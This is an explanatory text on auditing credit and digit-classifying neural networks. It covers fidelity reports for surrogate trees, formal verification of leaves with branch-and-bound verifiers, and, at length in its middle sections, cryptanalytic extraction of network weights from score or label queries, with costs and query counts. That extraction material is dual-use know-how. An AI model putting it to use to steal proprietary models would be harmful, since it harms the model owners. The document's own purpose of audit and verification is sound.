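A better arrangement would need fewer queries, but still far too many. If some input is more than 0.1 from every query, the difference can be zero at all the queries and still exceed 0.1 at that input. Balls of radius 0.1 around the queries must therefore cover the whole box. With 35 inputs, this takes at least 3 × 10⁴¹ balls, because their total volume must be at least that of the box. Berner and colleagues prove a similar upper limit, also exponential in the number of inputs, for networks with bounded weights.

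A Lipschitz bound is more useful near inputs the auditor has tested. Suppose the network's score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and one applicant scores 0.5 above the boundary between two labels. The network's label then can't change within a distance of 0.5 from that applicant. If the surrogate is a tree that gives the applicant the same label, the tree and the network agree on every input that is within that distance and in the same leaf as the applicant.

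Such guarantees might cover many real applicants if those applicants closely resemble one another, but the guarantees cover almost none of the input space. Balls of radius 0.1 around a year's queries would fill at most 8 × 10⁻²⁴ of the volume of the 35-dimensional box.

Queries alone cannot establish L. The steepest slope the auditor has found is only a lower bound on L, because an undiscovered spike may have much steeper sides. The auditor has to calculate L from the network's weights or trust a value from someone who has them.

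### What a fidelity report should contain

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of AI systems need similar protection against false findings. It treats an explanation as a surrogate for answering a stated distribution of questions, chosen from a stated class of models and judged by a stated measure of error. A report on a sampled fidelity test should include these three things and several others:

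- The exact versions of the network and the surrogate. Ma and Zhao point out that a certificate lapses when someone retrains the model or the inputs drift.
- The form of the surrogate, and what counted as agreement (the same label, for example, or scores within 0.01 of each other).
- The distribution of the test inputs and the part of the input space they cover. Poyiadzi and colleagues found that a simple surrogate generally becomes more faithful as its region shrinks, so anyone can raise a fidelity figure by covering less.
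- The number of fresh queries, the number of disagreements, and the resulting limit with its confidence level, separately for each distribution.
- The number of surrogates the auditor compared, and whether any test query helped to choose between them.
- The score of a trivial alternative. If the network approves 95 per cent of applicants, a rule that approves everyone has 95 per cent fidelity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends applying the same method to a network with random weights, to see whether it produces an equally convincing explanation.
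- Whether other surrogates fit equally well. Bastani and colleagues' trees often had different splits even though they came from the same model, so one tree's high fidelity doesn't show that the network relies on the features in its splits.
- Whether the claim is about average agreement, each piece of the surrogate or every input.

If a tree matched the credit network on 10,000 new applicants, the main claim could read: "After fixing the tree, we drew 10,000 applicants at random from this year's applications. The tree and the network gave the same label to all of them. With 95 per cent confidence, they disagree on at most 0.03 per cent of this year's applicants. We did not test applicants from other markets or check each leaf separately, and we cannot rule out disagreements on rare inputs."

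## Recovering the whole network from queries

The regions of a network are not independent, although dividing a query budget by the number of regions treats each one as something to learn separately. The credit network has at least 1.1 trillion regions, each with its own 35 slopes and a constant, and all of those numbers come from the same 6,401 weights and biases. Anyone who learned these parameters would know the formula in every region, including regions that no query had visited. Researchers have recovered the parameters of small networks from queries.

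### Thousands of unknowns instead of trillions

Queries can never reveal the parameters completely, because different parameters can give the same function. The function stays the same if the units within a layer are reordered, or if a unit's input weights and bias are multiplied by a positive number and its output weights are divided by the same number. The credit network has one free scale for each of its 160 hidden units, which leaves 6,241 numbers to find.

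A single linear function of 35 inputs takes only 36 queries to find, but a deep network's output depends on products of weights from different layers, and which weights take part depends on the unknown activation pattern. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) notes that numerical outputs do not turn exact recovery into ordinary linear regression. Like many papers, it treats recovery as a way to steal models, but an auditor could use the same methods. These methods find one unit at a time from its boundary instead of solving for all the parameters at once.

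### One unit from one boundary

Along the line y = −1, the output of the seven-region network is 0 until x reaches 0, x until x reaches 2, and 4 − x after that. The slope changes only where a unit switches on or off, so one unit's boundary passes through (0, −1) and another's through (2, −1).

A few queries are enough to locate such a break exactly. The output is 1 at both x = 1 and x = 3, with slope 1 at the first point and −1 at the second. The lines through these points with those slopes meet at x = 2, where both equal 2. A query there also returns 2, so the interval almost certainly contains only one break. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* introduced this shortcut to replace repeated halving of the interval, which takes one query for each binary digit of precision.

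The next step is to measure how each slope changes at the break. At (2, −1), the slope in x goes from 1 to −1 and the slope in y goes from 0 to −2, a change of (−2, −2). The change at a boundary is always a multiple of the switching unit's input weights, so this unit weights x and y equally. Its boundary passes through (2, −1), so the boundary is the line x + y = 1. This one break therefore gives the third unit's weights and bias, up to a scale factor. For the credit network, 36 queries on each side of a break would give all the slopes.

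The break doesn't show which side the unit is on. Since max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z), replacing a unit with its mirror image changes the output only by a linear function, which has no breaks. In the seven-region network, only one of the eight ways to choose the sides reproduces the output without an extra linear term. With 40 units there would be about a trillion ways to choose.

A quicker test is possible when a layer has no more units than inputs. The attacker starts at a point on one unit's boundary and moves the input so that only that unit's z changes, first up and then down. The output stays the same on the side where the unit is off. This works for the digit network's first layer but not the credit network's, because 35 inputs cannot control 40 units separately.

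### Peeling off a layer

Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its output for any input and treat the remaining layers as a smaller network. The original second layer is the first layer of this smaller network, so the attacker can apply the same steps to it.

The attacker can't set the second layer's inputs freely, because they are outputs of ReLU units and never negative. Also, about half of the first-layer units are off at a typical point. Their connections to the next layer have no effect there, so one break reveals only some of a second-layer unit's weights. The attacker has to find several breaks for the same unit, with different first-layer units on, and match the partial results using the weights they have in common.

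The attacker must also work out which layer each break belongs to. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that if the network's function changes at every boundary, then for almost all weights, a boundary bends exactly where it crosses one from an earlier layer. The bends therefore reveal the order of the layers, and the size of each bend reveals the weight between the two units. If the boundaries of every pair of connected units cross somewhere, the boundaries determine all the hidden layers, up to order and scale.

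In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. Some of the networks were untrained, and others had learned to recognise MNIST digits or to memorise 1,000 random points. They sometimes failed to recover a small fraction of the second-layer weights. For example, if one unit is always off when another is on, the weight between them may never affect the output, so no query can determine it.

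### Query counts and accuracy

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov compared the task to breaking a cipher whose secret key is the weights. The table gives their results for networks with one output. The weight counts follow from the layer sizes and exclude biases. The last column is an upper bound on the difference between the original and extracted networks' outputs for any input in the unit box.

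| Inputs | Hidden layers | Weights | Queries | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10, 10 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10 | 20, 20 | 620 | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 784 | 32 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784 | 128 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

For comparison, Rolnick and Körding's method needed 4.2 million queries on the first of these networks and left an error of up to 0.09. On the second, it failed in all ten attempts.

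These recoveries took between 24 and about 310 queries per weight. At the same rates, recovering the credit network would take between 150,000 and 1.9 million queries and cost at most $1,900 at the assumed price. The auditor would then know the formula in every region, even though the queries could fall in at most 6 × 10⁻³⁰ of the network's estimated regions.

That calculation assumes that the method works on the credit network, and in 2020 it would not have. For layers wider than their input, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had to try every combination of signs, which is 2⁴⁰ for each of the credit network's layers. They also assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any input at all, and receives complete scores computed in 64-bit arithmetic. (A probability is as good as a score if it is equally precise, because its log-odds are the score.)

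Precision matters because the method measures slopes from tiny steps, and errors grow from layer to layer. In their tests, an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can prevent recovery of the third. To reduce such errors, they used the approximate weights to predict where a unit's boundary should be, queried nearby to find its actual position, and solved for the weights again.

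Later work removed some of these limits. In *Normal Alignment*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) credit Canales-Martínez and colleagues with finding the signs in polynomial time in 2024, which means the running time grows like a fixed power of the network's size rather than exponentially. *Navigating the Deep* found that existing methods still failed beyond the third hidden layer and, according to Tang and colleagues, extended practical recovery to eight. Rounding errors are still the main obstacle to recovering a deep network from start to finish with its method.

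*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) also presents an exact algorithm that provably runs in polynomial time. It works for networks with one hidden layer, under mild general-position assumptions, and for many networks with two. (The "three layers" include the output layer.) The networks with two hidden layers include most of those whose first layer has fewer units than there are inputs and fewer than the second layer has. The digit network narrowly misses this description because both of its hidden layers have 256 units, and the credit network has too many layers.

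### Recovery from labels alone

Many providers return only a label, which stays the same across most boundaries between regions. An attacker can still find the decision boundary, where the label changes. This boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where it crosses a unit's boundary, because the network's slopes change there.

Suppose the seven-region network returns "yes" when its output is above ½ and "no" otherwise. Its decision boundary bends at (½, 0) and (1½, 0). Both points are on the line y = 0, where the second unit switches, so they determine that line. The bends at (0, ½) and (0, 1½) determine the first unit's line in the same way. The third unit's line, x + y = 1, can't be found this way, because the output is at least 1 everywhere on it and the decision boundary never crosses it.

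With three inputs, the decision boundary is a folded sheet and each fold is a line. Two different folds in the same unit's plane determine that plane. With 35 inputs, a fold has 33 dimensions and a unit's hyperplane has 34, so two different folds still determine the hyperplane of a first-layer unit. Deeper units usually need more folds, since each fold shows only part of their weights.

The first label-only method, published in 2024, took exponential time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) then reported a polynomial-time method. Sorting the folds by unit was slow, but *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reported a speed-up of several orders of magnitude and an extension to LeNet-5, an early convolutional network for reading digits.

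Finding the signs was also unreliable. The 2024 polynomial method follows the decision boundary in both directions from a fold and guesses that the unit is on in the direction where a later unit switches sooner. When Tang and colleagues tested this on a network with eight hidden layers of 64 units, individual guesses were right only 52 to 57 per cent of the time. Their own method compares the two flat pieces that meet at a fold. The network's slopes across the decision boundary tend to be steeper where the unit is on, because the unit's weights contribute to them there. Combined with an algebraic test, this comparison identified all 512 signs correctly.

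An attacker who sees only labels needs many more queries than one who sees scores. For a network with 64 inputs and hidden layers of 96, 96, 96 and 32 units, Tang and colleagues used about 440 million label queries to find the signs alone, assuming the attacker already knew everything else about the layer and the ones before it. At the assumed price and rate limit, those queries would cost $440,000 and take 51 days.

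### Units that almost never switch

All these methods rely on observing units switch on or off. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) show in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that some units in deep networks hardly ever switch.

Ito and colleagues trained five networks on MNIST and five on Fashion-MNIST, each with 20 layers and 256 units per hidden layer. On average, the networks correctly classified 94.7 per cent of test images for MNIST and 84.8 per cent for Fashion-MNIST. For each layer, Ito and colleagues estimated how often each unit was on for random Gaussian inputs, then recorded the lowest chance of any unit being on and the lowest chance of any unit being off. Both fell exponentially with depth. They found the same in an untrained network, using 10⁹ inputs. Even with that many, a unit whose chance of switching is one in 100 billion will probably look as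 if it never switches.

The attack needs at least two folds for every unit, and it finds them by searching between pairs of random inputs with different labels. If a unit is on with probability p, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). In a search that produced a million folds, each unit's share was roughly proportional to this probability.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues assumed that a polynomial number of queries would produce enough folds for every unit. This is reasonable if units switch about equally often. But if the rarest unit's chance of switching is three times smaller in each layer than in the one before, it falls by a factor of about 3.5 billion over 20 layers, and the number of queries needed to find the folds rises by the same factor. The number of queries then grows exponentially with depth, even if the computation for each fold is polynomial.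 If a unit never switches, no number of queries will reveal its boundary.

Missing a unit that is nearly always off (Ito and colleagues call it dead) rarely changes anything, because the unit almost always outputs zero. But a unit that is nearly always on (a persistent unit) passes a varying number to the next layer, so an attacker who leaves it out will calculate that layer's inputs wrongly. The points on a next-layer boundary will then no longer fit a linear equation in the remaining units, and the best fit will give the wrong weights.

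Ito and colleagues measured the effect of missing a persistent unit by leaving one out in the ninth layer and recovering units in the tenth. The error, defined as one minus the cosine of the angle between the true and recovered weights, fell at first as they collected more folds, then levelled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, falling roughly in proportion to 1/d for MNIST and 1/d^1.5 for Fashion-MNIST, where d is the width, but an attacker can't choose the width. Using scores instead of labels probably wouldn't solve the problem either, because neither reveals a boundary that no query crosses.

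### Working around a persistent unit

The solution that Ito and colleagues propose, cross-layer extraction, takes advantage of the fact that a persistent unit is linear while it stays on. Suppose the unit computes v·h + b from the previous layer's output h, and a unit in the next layer gives it weight w. Its contribution to the next unit's z is then

w(v·h + b) = (wv)·h + wb.

The next unit therefore behaves as if it were connected directly to h with weights wv. Folds on its boundary reveal those weights, and so v up to scale, even though the persistent unit never switches.

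If a layer has several persistent units, each next-layer boundary reveals only a weighted sum of their weight vectors. With enough boundaries, the attacker can find the space that these vectors span, but not the individual vectors. The copy can use any set of vectors that spans the same space, as long as it leaves out the ReLU for those units. Ito and colleagues tested this on networks whose fourth layers had 1, 2 and 13 persistent units, and recovered the space to within an angle of about 10⁻⁸.

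The copy gives the same labels as the original network only while the persistent units stay on and the dead units stay off. If there are n persistent and m dead units, and each changes state with probability at most ε, the labels match with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε. With 20 such units and ε at one in a billion, they match on at least 99.999998 per cent of inputs.

This percentage is an average over Gaussian noise inputs, and a unit that never changes state on noise may do so on real images. Dead units also matter to someone who wants to rule out rare errors, because a hidden spike depends on a unit that is off almost everywhere.

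The theory also assumes that the attacker can locate folds without numerical error. Ito and colleagues leave open whether the method works reliably with realistic errors.

### Full recoveries in 2026

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) used only output labels to recover trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. They describe this as the first such demonstration on trained deep networks. An earlier demonstration used a network whose designers had chosen its weights for the purpose.

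Their method recovered every unit except those that were dead or nearly so. It found no persistent units, but some individual weights were unreachable. A weight between two units is unreachable when the earlier unit is never on at the points where the later unit switches, although both can be on elsewhere. Such a weight affects the output but not the later unit's boundary, so the researchers used cross-layer extraction to find it from the layer after the later unit's.

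For every network tested, the copy and the original gave the same label on more than 98 per cent of 100,000 Gaussian inputs. This is good agreement on labels, but a copy could still differ from its original on almost 2,000 of those inputs, and the test didn't cover images of digits or clothing. Even perfect agreement on labels would not determine the scores, because multiplying all of them by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged.

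Researchers have also recovered networks from scores without knowing the architecture. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) guess that a layer has one unit, then two, and so on, running part of the recovery each time. If the guess is too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each unit that doesn't exist. A second method, for networks whose layers don't get wider, uses the test that raises and lowers one unit's z. The output stays the same in exactly one direction if the guess is right, and changes in both if the guess is too low.

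Shen and colleagues recovered the architecture correctly in every network they tested, up to one with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 10 outputs. For this network, the faster of their two methods took about 8.4 million queries and 44 minutes, with an output error of at most about 10⁻⁸. In some other runs, they supplied the correct signs instead of recovering them.

The network in their experiments that most resembles the credit network has 40 inputs, hidden layers of 50 and 60 units, and 5,720 parameters. Both networks have hidden layers wider than their inputs. Recovery took 5.9 million queries and about six minutes, so an auditor with $10,000 could afford it at the assumed price.

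### When the number of parameters matters more

The objection to counting regions is right for a small ReLU network with ordinary weights, a known form and precise scores, because a few million queries can reveal the formula in more regions than anyone could visit on any budget. The credit network may well qualify, since it is close in size to the network with 5,720 parameters and its four hidden layers are within the depth that researchers have reached. The digit network also has the right form, but its hidden layers are four times as wide as those in Shen and colleagues' largest example. Recovering it would take about 41 million queries at the same number of queries per parameter.

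If an auditor knows, for example, that the network has exactly 160 hidden units and has recovered all 160 accurately, no unit is left to produce an undiscovered spike. An auditor who infers the architecture from queries can't rule out such a spike, because queries reveal only units that switched. Comparing the copy's outputs with the original's can't rule one out either, because the comparison covers only a sample of inputs. The tiny worst-case errors in published results come from comparing the recovered weights with the true ones, which an outside auditor doesn't have.

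The objection is much weaker when the outputs are imprecise. Rolnick and Körding note that adding noise to the outputs defeats their method. Networks that run in 16-bit arithmetic give only about three significant digits, so a tiny step in the input may not change the output at all, and a larger step may cross several boundaries. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) treats the polynomial-time attacks as inapplicable to its larger convolutional networks, partly for reasons like these and partly because of the networks' architecture. Great depth also makes recovery harder, because switching becomes nearly impossible to observe in more of the units. Networks with smooth activation functions have no breaks to find.

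Successful recovery produces a copy of the network that is no easier to read than the original. The copy has the same regions and thousands of weights, with the units in an arbitrary order. Anyone who wants a short decision tree still has to build one, but can compare it with known weights instead of relying only on sampled outputs.

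## Checking a surrogate against the network's weights

An auditor who has the network's weights can prove that a surrogate is right on every input in a whole box at once. For a decision tree, the number of proofs starts from the number of leaves, so a tree with 16 leaves needs 16 proofs however many regions the network has. Each proof can still take a very long time, because a leaf of a readable tree usually covers a large part of the input space. (If the auditor recovered the weights by querying, the proof is about the recovered copy.)

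### One proof per leaf

Each split in an ordinary decision tree compares one feature with a threshold. The conditions along a branch therefore give some features a lower or upper limit, and features that the branch never mentions keep their full valid range. The inputs that reach a leaf form a box. If the leaf predicts a score c and the claim allows a tolerance ε, the auditor has to prove that

c − ε ≤ f(x) ≤ c + ε for every x in the box.

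If the leaf predicts a label, the credit network's score must stay on one side of the threshold throughout the box. For the digit network, one of the ten scores must stay above the other nine, so there are nine comparisons per leaf. Rule lists work similarly, but inputs that reach a later rule have failed all the earlier ones, so the auditor may have to split the remaining region into several boxes.

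The claim is often false for a small tree, and then no proof can succeed. In a balanced tree with 16 leaves, each leaf is reached through four splits, so it restricts at most four of the credit network's 35 features. Suppose each of the other 31 can move the score by 0.1 and their effects add up. The score then varies by 3.1 within the leaf, so any constant prediction is off by at least 1.55 somewhere in it. An auditor checking such a tree should expect counterexamples, and may need more leaves or a linear formula in each leaf.

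### One leaf by hand

For example, a surrogate tree for the seven-region network, f = h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃, might have a leaf that predicts ½ whenever x and y are both between 0 and 1. If the claimed tolerance is 0.75, the network's output has to stay between −0.25 and 1.25 on that square.

Interval bounds follow the range of each quantity through the network. In this box, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. The third unit's z, x + y − 1, lies between −1 and 1, so h₃ lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least 0 + 0 − 2 = −2 and at most 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. This range is valid but too wide to prove the claim, while the true range is 0 to 1. No input reaches the lower bound of −2, because h₁ = h₂ = 0 requires x = y = 0 and h₃ = 1 requires x = y = 1.

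Smaller boxes leave less room for such impossible combinations. Cutting the leaf into four squares gives these bounds:

| x | y | h₃ | Bounds on f | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to ½ | 0 to ½ | 0 | 0 to 1 | yes |
| ½ to 1 | 0 to ½ | 0 to ½ | −½ to 1½ | no |
| 0 to ½ | ½ to 1 | 0 to ½ | −½ to 1½ | no |
| ½ to 1 | ½ to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | no |

Cutting the three unproved squares into quarters gives 12 smaller ones, of which eight pass. Cutting the remaining four gives 16 more, all of which pass. The proof takes 33 bound calculations in total and covers every point in the leaf.

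Tighter bounds reduce the amount of splitting needed. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard method that keeps each quantity as a linear formula in the inputs plus a margin of error. If a unit's z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then max(0, z) always lies between λz and λ(z − l), where λ = u/(u − l). Here l = −1 and u = 1, so λ is ½ and h₃ lies between (x + y − 1)/2 and (x + y)/2. Substituting these into f = x + y − 2h₃ cancels x and y and leaves bounds of exactly 0 and 1, without any splitting. The bounds are seldom this tight for deep networks, because every unit that might switch adds a margin of error and the margins build up from layer to layer.

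### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure:

1. Calculate bounds on the network's output over the box. If they are within the tolerance, the box is proved.
2. If not, run the network on a few promising points in the box, for instance by following its gradient. If the surrogate is wrong at one of them, stop and return that point.
3. Otherwise split the box in two and repeat both steps on each half.

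The split can halve the range of one input, as in the example, or separate the cases where a unit is on and off. In the example, only the third unit can switch inside the leaf. When it is off, the output is x + y, and when it is on, the output is 2 − x − y. The output stays between 0 and 1 in both cases, so no further splits are needed. Splitting on units always finishes, at least in exact arithmetic, because the network is linear once the state of every unit is fixed. Halving input ranges may never finish, because with a tolerance of exactly ½, the lower interval bound for the square touching the corner (1, 1) is slightly below 0 however small that square gets.

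If the claimed tolerance is 0.4, the claim is false, and step 2 can return the point (0, 0), where the output is 0 and the leaf predicts ½. The auditor can then split the leaf, change its prediction and run the check again. Unlike a sampled test, a proof doesn't need fresh inputs after each revision.

A mixed-integer solver can perform the same check using the on/off variables used earlier for counting regions. It searches the box for the inputs that maximize and minimize f(x) − c, without listing every pattern. If the solver runs out of time, it still gives a valid upper bound on the largest difference, so the auditor can at least claim a wider tolerance.

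In the worst case, splitting on units enumerates regions. If 60 of the credit network's 160 units could switch inside a leaf, there would be up to 2⁶⁰ cases, which would take more than 36,000 years at a million linear programs a second. Good bounds avoid most of this work by settling huge groups of regions at once, but no known method always does. Teuber and colleagues note that finding an input that violates such a claim is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but any answer can be checked quickly.

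### Sizes that verifiers can handle

Programs that carry out these proofs, called verifiers, are tested against each other in a public competition every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 of them did on 3,618 problems, each with a time limit. The table shows results on eight of the benchmarks for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which ran on a single graphics processor.

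| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | What each problem covers | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | the whole square from −2 to 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| cersyve | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | all states of a controlled system | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 203,000 | one piece of a surrogate | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | a range of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
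| SAT ReLU | 2 to 100 | 100 to 35,000 | the whole unit box | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 4,000 | a box around variants of one sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CORA | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 or 1.1 million | images close to a given one | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| VGGNet16 | 150,528 | 138 million | changes to some or all pixels of a photograph | 18 | 0 | 0 |

LinearizeNN closely matches this section's task. Its network steers a taxiing aircraft, and its designers replaced the network with a set of linear models, each with its own box of inputs and a margin of error. Nine verifiers settled all 60 problems, and the network stayed within the margin in all but one.

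One of those nine, SobolBox, doesn't use the weights. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a claim holds if the extremes it finds are within the limits. This method gave the right answer every time on LinearizeNN. On a benchmark of image generators with five inputs, the organisers penalised two of its 21 answers, probably because it had missed violations that other tools found.

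The difficulty of a proof depends less on the number of parameters than on how many units can switch inside the box. α,β-CROWN could prove claims about a network with 138 million parameters because each problem covers only inputs close to one photograph. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, makes proofs harder by rewriting a network so that more units can switch while the network still computes the same function.

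The credit network is closest to safeNLP in number of inputs and parameters, but the safeNLP networks have a single hidden layer and their boxes are small. SAT ReLU covers the whole unit box with up to 100 inputs, but its networks also have one hidden layer, and they encode logical formulas. The cersyve networks have at most six inputs. None of these benchmarks combines 35 inputs, four hidden layers and full feature ranges, so they don't show whether a verifier could resolve the leaves of a credit tree. The prospects are worse for the digit network. The CORA networks have seven layers of 250 units, and 28 of the 180 problems remained unresolved after about 30 seconds each, even though each problem covers only images close to a given one. A leaf that restricts a few pixels and leaves the other 780 free covers a far larger region.

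Verifiers can also bound smooth functions such as softmax, so they don't need linear regions. The competition included two tiny vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 claims about them, and another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. The designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so this benchmark would rarely expose a false proof.

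### Errors in the proofs

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof is harder to check, and verifiers have bugs. On the competition's main set of problems, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, nnenum gave 58, α,β-CROWN gave one, and PyRAT and Vibecheck gave none. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an auditor can run two unrelated verifiers on each leaf.

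Rounding is another source of error. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) notes that many verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds every result. A proof about the real-valued function therefore doesn't strictly apply to the deployed network. VNN-LIB is the standard language for stating verification problems, and its new version requires users to state whether real-number reasoning is acceptable. If the claimed tolerance is 0.75, proving a bound of 0.749 leaves some room for rounding.

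### Proofs that compare two models directly

A surrogate that is itself a network, such as a pruned copy, has no leaves to check. Bounding each network separately and subtracting gives a loose bound on their difference. Suppose the surrogate is the seven-region network with its last weight changed from −2 to −1.9. For x and y between 0 and 1, both networks' outputs range from 0 to 1, so separate bounds show only that they differ by at most 1. But the original's output minus the surrogate's is exactly −0.1h₃, which lies between −0.1 and 0.

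Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, directly bounds the difference between two networks, layer by layer. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, it was typically more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN. The method did not help prove that two networks always choose the same class, and they argue that no version of it would. They therefore propose a weaker claim, that the networks agree wherever the original is confident. VeryDiff proved more than four times as many such claims as α,β-CROWN. It is fast because the two networks have similar weights in matching layers, which a decision tree doesn't have.

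VNN-LIB 2.0 can state a problem about two networks, and it has a declaration for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. The 2026 competition included 50 problems called "isomorphic ACAS Xu", and α,β-CROWN proved 46 of them and refuted the other four. The organisers have not yet published a description of these problems, so it isn't clear how closely the networks had to agree.

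There is less work on comparing a network with a tree. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (2024) compares a network with a surrogate made of eight decision trees. It calculates the exact probability that the two disagree in a small neighbourhood of each of 100 test inputs, rather than only whether they disagree. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a ReLU network into an equivalent tree, and verification was much faster on the trees in two simulated control tasks. The conversion suits small controllers, but a tree with a linear formula in each leaf needs at least one leaf for every different linear function in the network, so an exact copy of the credit network's scores would have too many leaves to read.

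The difficulty also depends on the original model. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, two trees are easy to compare by going through their leaves, but deciding whether a single tree matches an ensemble of trees is NP-hard.

### When a proof is out of reach

If the verifier runs out of time on some leaves, the auditor can make a weaker claim, such as one covering a smaller input domain. But keeping only the middle 98 per cent of each of 35 independent features would exclude about half of all applicants. The auditor can also exclude impossible combinations of features, which shrinks the domain without removing any real applicant. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express such conditions, for example "no more overdue accounts than total accounts".

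An auditor can also combine proofs with sampling. Suppose a verifier proves that a tree matches the network throughout 12 of its 16 leaves, which receive 90 per cent of applicants, and 3,000 fresh applicants from the other four leaves show no disagreement. By the rule of three, the disagreement rate in those four leaves is at most 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, so the overall rate is at most 0.01 per cent. The auditor would have to draw about 30,000 applicants to find 3,000 in the unproved leaves, and finding no disagreement among all 30,000 would give the same overall limit without proofs. The proofs add certainty about every input in the 12 leaves, including those no applicant has submitted.

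A report on such a check should give both the share of leaves proved and the share of applicants who fall in them, because the two can differ widely. Within a leaf, the share of area proved can also differ from the share of inputs. In the worked example, 12 of the 16 quarter-width squares pass before the last round of splitting. An auditor who stopped there would have proved three quarters of the leaf's area, but perhaps a very different share of the inputs that reach it.

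The network can also handle inputs that fall in the unproved leaves. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes hybrid models, in which a readable model handles part of the input space and a black box handles the rest. In this example, the tree would handle 90 per cent of applicants and the network the other 10 per cent. The combined model would match the network, within the proved tolerance, on every valid input.
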